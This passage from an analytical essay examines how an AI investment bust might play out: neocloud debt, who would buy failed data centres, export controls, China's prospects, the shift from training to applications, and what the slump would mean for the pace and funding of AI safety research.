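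Meta might hardly notice such a takeover, because the lenders would have every reason to keep the chips running so that Meta kept paying. They would be in more trouble if Meta stopped paying, since they would have to find new customers at whatever rent the market offered. From mid-2027 at the latest, the subsidiary must have at least $1.15 available for every dollar of loan payments due. At that minimum, a 13 percent drop in its cash would leave just enough to cover the payments.

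Other lenders already depend on the borrower finding a second customer. In August CoreWeave announced a loan that lasts about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three. Lenders also protect themselves by limiting how much they lend. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding It Up* that CoreWeave's loan terms allow up to 90 cents on the dollar against contracts with highly rated customers and 75 cents against others, including the leading AI developers.

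A neocloud with full data centres could still fail if it had to refinance a loan and nobody would lend. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) gives the example of a $700 million loan backed by chips that cost $1 billion. H100 rents fell 57 percent in about two years to October 2025. If resale prices fell as much, the chips would be worth only $430 million. But the example leaves out repayments. A borrower that repaid the loan evenly over five years would owe $420 million after two, slightly less than the chips were worth. The danger is greatest with loans that leave most of the repayment until the end.

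If a whole company files for bankruptcy in the United States, the law normally stops lenders from seizing its assets straight away. With the court's approval, the company can cancel leases and other contracts it cannot afford and sell data centres free of their old debts. Secured lenders can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash, so they may become the owners without spending more money.

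*What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) reports analysts' views that a failed neocloud's assets would probably be sold or come under new control, and that customers might face new prices. A customer that used the chips only for training could move elsewhere with some delay. Moving a service that people use every day, along with its data, would be harder, and spare capacity was scarce in November.

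Lenders may also struggle to run what they take over. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal that xAI signed in June 2025. If xAI defaults, its lenders can take over the Colossus data centre, with its 200,000 chips, and rent it out until they have recovered their money. McNulty doubts that they would want to, because the staff know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable but have not written it down. McNulty estimates 50 chip failures a day from Meta's count of interruptions, but NCSA's rate for H100s would imply only four or five. Even at the lower rate, lenders would need to keep the staff or hire another operator.

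If a tenant defaults on a lease, the landlord still owns the site and has to find a new tenant. SB Energy is building a campus in Ohio that OpenAI has leased for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price and then for a buyer (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). If SB Energy recovers less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference, up to $105 billion in total. For example, if a building guaranteed at $10 billion sold for $6 billion, Nvidia would pay $4 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but probably could not if it were insolvent.

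A rescue investor can prevent a default by putting in money earlier, as Jane Street did at CoreWeave. Analysts told Burns (2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*) that heavily indebted neoclouds still had other ways to raise funds. Customers may have the strongest reason to help. In 2026, Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both neoclouds (Gibson, 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*). If either company ran out of money during construction, Anthropic might find it cheaper to invest in the supplier than to replace the lost capacity.

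### The likely buyers

| Buyer | What it could do with the chips | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Rent them out or train their own models | Large spending commitments of their own |
| AI developers | Train and run models | Existing contracts and dependence on investors |
| Sovereign funds | Rent them out or reserve them for their own country's projects | Security reviews and export rules |
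| Private credit firms | Rent them out through a hired operator | Little experience of running data centres |
| Governments | Use them for defence or public research | Cost and political opposition |

Hyperscalers have the staff and customers to use the chips immediately. Feeley expects hyperscalers, sovereign funds and other companies with strong credit to buy failed neoclouds' sites at a fraction of their cost, mainly for the power connections. US power projects completed in 2025 took a median of 61 months to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. That figure covers power plants and storage, so it is only a rough guide to how long a data centre would wait.

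Insurance rules also favour buyers with strong credit. American life insurers, which lend heavily to data centres, must hold about nine times as much capital against a bond rated B as against one rated A−. A company with weak credit would therefore find it hard to borrow the money to buy computing power cheaply after a bust.

Some forecasters expect drastic consolidation. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with neoclouds, predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the more than 200 of them. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) reports a forecast that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will struggle to stay independent. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an online essay about large language models (LLMs) and AI safety, expects survivors such as Google to have their pick of researchers and nearly finished sites.

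Anthropic is the AI developer most clearly able to buy chips. It raised $81.3 billion in its November share offering, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). At $40,000 per installed chip, that would buy about two million H100s, or four million at half price. But Anthropic has committed almost as much to Nscale and Lambda alone. In a bust, it might gain more by renegotiating its rents than by buying chips.

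Sovereign funds can wait years for a return, as the Singaporean state-owned company that bought Global Crossing did. Private credit firms have lent so much against chips that they might end up owning them if borrowers default. Their role may also grow, as Nvidia has announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, KKR and three other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. Since these firms have no models to train, they would mostly rent the chips to whoever paid the most.

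A government might step in if it considered a site too important to close, as Feeley suggests, but it would be more likely to rescue the financial system first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Odlyzko expects the Federal Reserve to inject huge amounts of cash, as it did after 2008. That could help existing owners and lenders keep their assets, but Odlyzko warns that it would also increase public debt and inequality.

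US export controls still apply to a chip after a bankruptcy sale. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to "approved customers" in China, a policy that could change quickly, according to Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). Restrictions in 2026 stopped many Chinese customers from using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A Chinese company that bought a failed neocloud's chips therefore could not count on being allowed to ship them home or use them where they were. Other foreign buyers could own chips that stayed in the United States, but a large purchase might need a national security review.

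### Whether cheap computing would spread

Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues that a glut of "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" would not help newcomers challenge the largest technology companies, because those companies can easily afford the newest hardware, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. After the telecom crash, by contrast, newcomers could buy fibre that lasted for decades.

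This argument is persuasive about competition at the frontier, but universities and start-ups can do useful work without matching Google. At $1.30 an hour, near the middle of current A100 rents, $1 million a year rents about 90 chips around the clock. At 50 cents, just above the running cost, it would rent about 230. That would be a big improvement for a university laboratory, though Colossus has about a thousand times as many chips.

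Users of open-weight models would gain in the same way. If the rent for an A100 fell by 60 percent, the cost of running gpt-oss-120b on it would fall from about $0.12 to $0.05 per million tokens. But AI companies might release fewer new open models if they also ran short of money.

A bust could therefore concentrate ownership and still make computing available to more people, but only if rents fell. They might not fall if neoclouds failed because of their debts while demand stayed strong, because financially stronger owners would take over the chips and could charge as much as before.

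### Whether China would gain

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that a crash could help Chinese AI companies win much of the world market. American companies that lost their funding would cut staff, raise prices and concentrate on customers who could still pay, including the Pentagon, which had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese companies could then offer cheaper open models to developing countries and to businesses that American companies no longer served.

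The argument is strongest if widespread use matters more than having the best model. Many customers need only a cheap model that is good enough, and switching gets harder once they have built it into their systems. Chatham House points to Chinese success in phones, solar power and electric cars. It also expects China to cope better with a crash because the state funds Chinese AI alongside private investors. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that Chinese policy focuses on using AI in areas such as manufacturing and public services, so China is less exposed to speculation about frontier models.

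China's stock market has not been insulated, however. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that the technology-heavy STAR 50 index fell about 40 percent from its midyear peak by late October 2026, wiping out roughly $480 billion. The Nasdaq's steepest weekly fall came later, in November, and was only 10 percent. The Chinese crash shows that Chinese AI companies may lose private funding before their American competitors do, but it does not disprove Chatham House's argument, because the state can keep funding projects after private investors leave.

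China also has much less computing power than the United States. Five American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so all Chinese owners together had well under 29 percent. Subtracting the planned spending of the four largest American companies from TrendForce's total for 2026 leaves about $220–240 billion for Oracle and four Chinese companies combined, at most a third of what those four American companies plan to spend. Chinese companies would struggle to serve a large part of the world from their own data centres.

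Chinese developers would not have to own the computing power if customers ran their open models themselves. A crash that made chips cheap outside China would make this easier, and surplus American-built equipment could help Chinese models spread. But cheap chips would also help American companies cut their prices. Chatham House expects those prices to rise, which is plausible for developers that had been selling at a loss but less convincing for a company such as Google, which could respond to a glut by undercutting its competitors, as telecom carriers with idle fibre did.

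Chatham House also assumed in December 2025 that language models were reaching a performance plateau. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest otherwise. The commercial argument could still hold without a plateau, but American companies would have more to sell than Chatham House assumed.

### From training to applications

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that slower construction could free developers from an expensive race. They think existing models are already good enough for almost all normal business uses. OpenAI and Anthropic keep training bigger ones because each fears the other will get ahead, just as railway companies built lines because they expected their rivals to. If both had less computing power, neither could expect to win many customers with a better model. They could then spend less on training and more on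 serving customers, which brings in the revenue.

As evidence, MacCarthy and Klaus note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had levelled off at about 11 percent of the revenue from the company's tools. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a steady share of growing revenue still means growing sales, and developers can use a large model to train the cheaper ones that most customers choose.

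They are not sure their own strategy would be profitable. Companies are moving to open-weight models and sending simple tasks to cheaper ones, and Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineers from using advanced AI tools. The Bank of England estimates that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024.

If developers did make this change, frontier AI would advance more slowly. In the earlier calculation, halving a developer's R&D compute stalled its progress for about 18 months. The effect would be much the same whether the developer had lost those chips in a bust or moved them to serving customers. MacCarthy and Klaus would probably not consider this much of a loss, since they think businesses will need decades to make full use of AI anyway.

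Scarce computing power might also make the race between developers worse. When supply is fixed, each chip one developer gets leaves one fewer for its competitors. Customers can also switch quickly to better models, as they do on OpenRouter, so a developer that stopped training on its own could soon lose them. Stopping would be safer if its competitors slowed down too, but Google, which owns most of its chips, would have less need to slow down.

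### What a bust could mean for AI safety

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* warns that a crash would damage research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People would dismiss warnings about dangerous AI as advertising that had helped inflate the bubble. Funders and journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would choose other fields. The loss of recruits could outlast the funding shortage, because a field that stops training people takes years to rebuild.

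After a crash, AI companies would have reason to cut safety work, since much of it brings in no direct revenue and it uses chips that could serve paying customers. Finished models would remain in use, though, and cheaper computing could let more people use them. Companies might then have fewer people to study safety problems that were still spreading.

The main benefit of a bust would be more time for safety research. In the earlier example, a lasting drop in compute growth from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year made progress in AI's time horizon about four times slower. If half of all safety researchers left, the rest would still put in about twice as many working years before AI reached a given milestone as the full group would have without the slowdown. The gain would disappear if about three quarters of them left, and it would be much smaller if investment recovered after a year or two.

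The essay overstates the case for extra time when it treats a bubble as proof that LLMs are not a route to artificial general intelligence. It also accepts that AI could transform the economy while its developers failed to profit, in which case their bankruptcy would be weak evidence of how close the technology was to general intelligence. A safety researcher who relaxed after a purely financial crash could be making a serious mistake.

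Some people in online discussions see a crash as a political opportunity, because AI companies would have less money and influence for lobbying, and governments might find it easier to pass rules such as mandatory approval before a model's release. That would require legislators to stay interested in AI after investors had lost interest, and the essay casts doubt on whether they would.

The extra time could also end suddenly if a rich company bought cheap chips to speed up its research, as Transformer suggests. If chips that had cost $40,000 sold for $4,000, the same budget would buy ten times as much computing power. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. That increase would otherwise take more than four months if the time horizon doubles every 89 days, or more than ten months if it doubles every seven months.

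The buyer could then use the extra chips for experiments, so the initial jump might lead to a longer period of fast progress. Researchers who had spent the slump learning to do more with less compute could apply those methods at a much larger scale. Safety teams that had shrunk during the slump would have little time to hire staff and test the new models. The jump would probably be largest within a few years of the crash, while the chips were still fairly modern. It would require one company to gather enough of them in well-connected sites with enough power.
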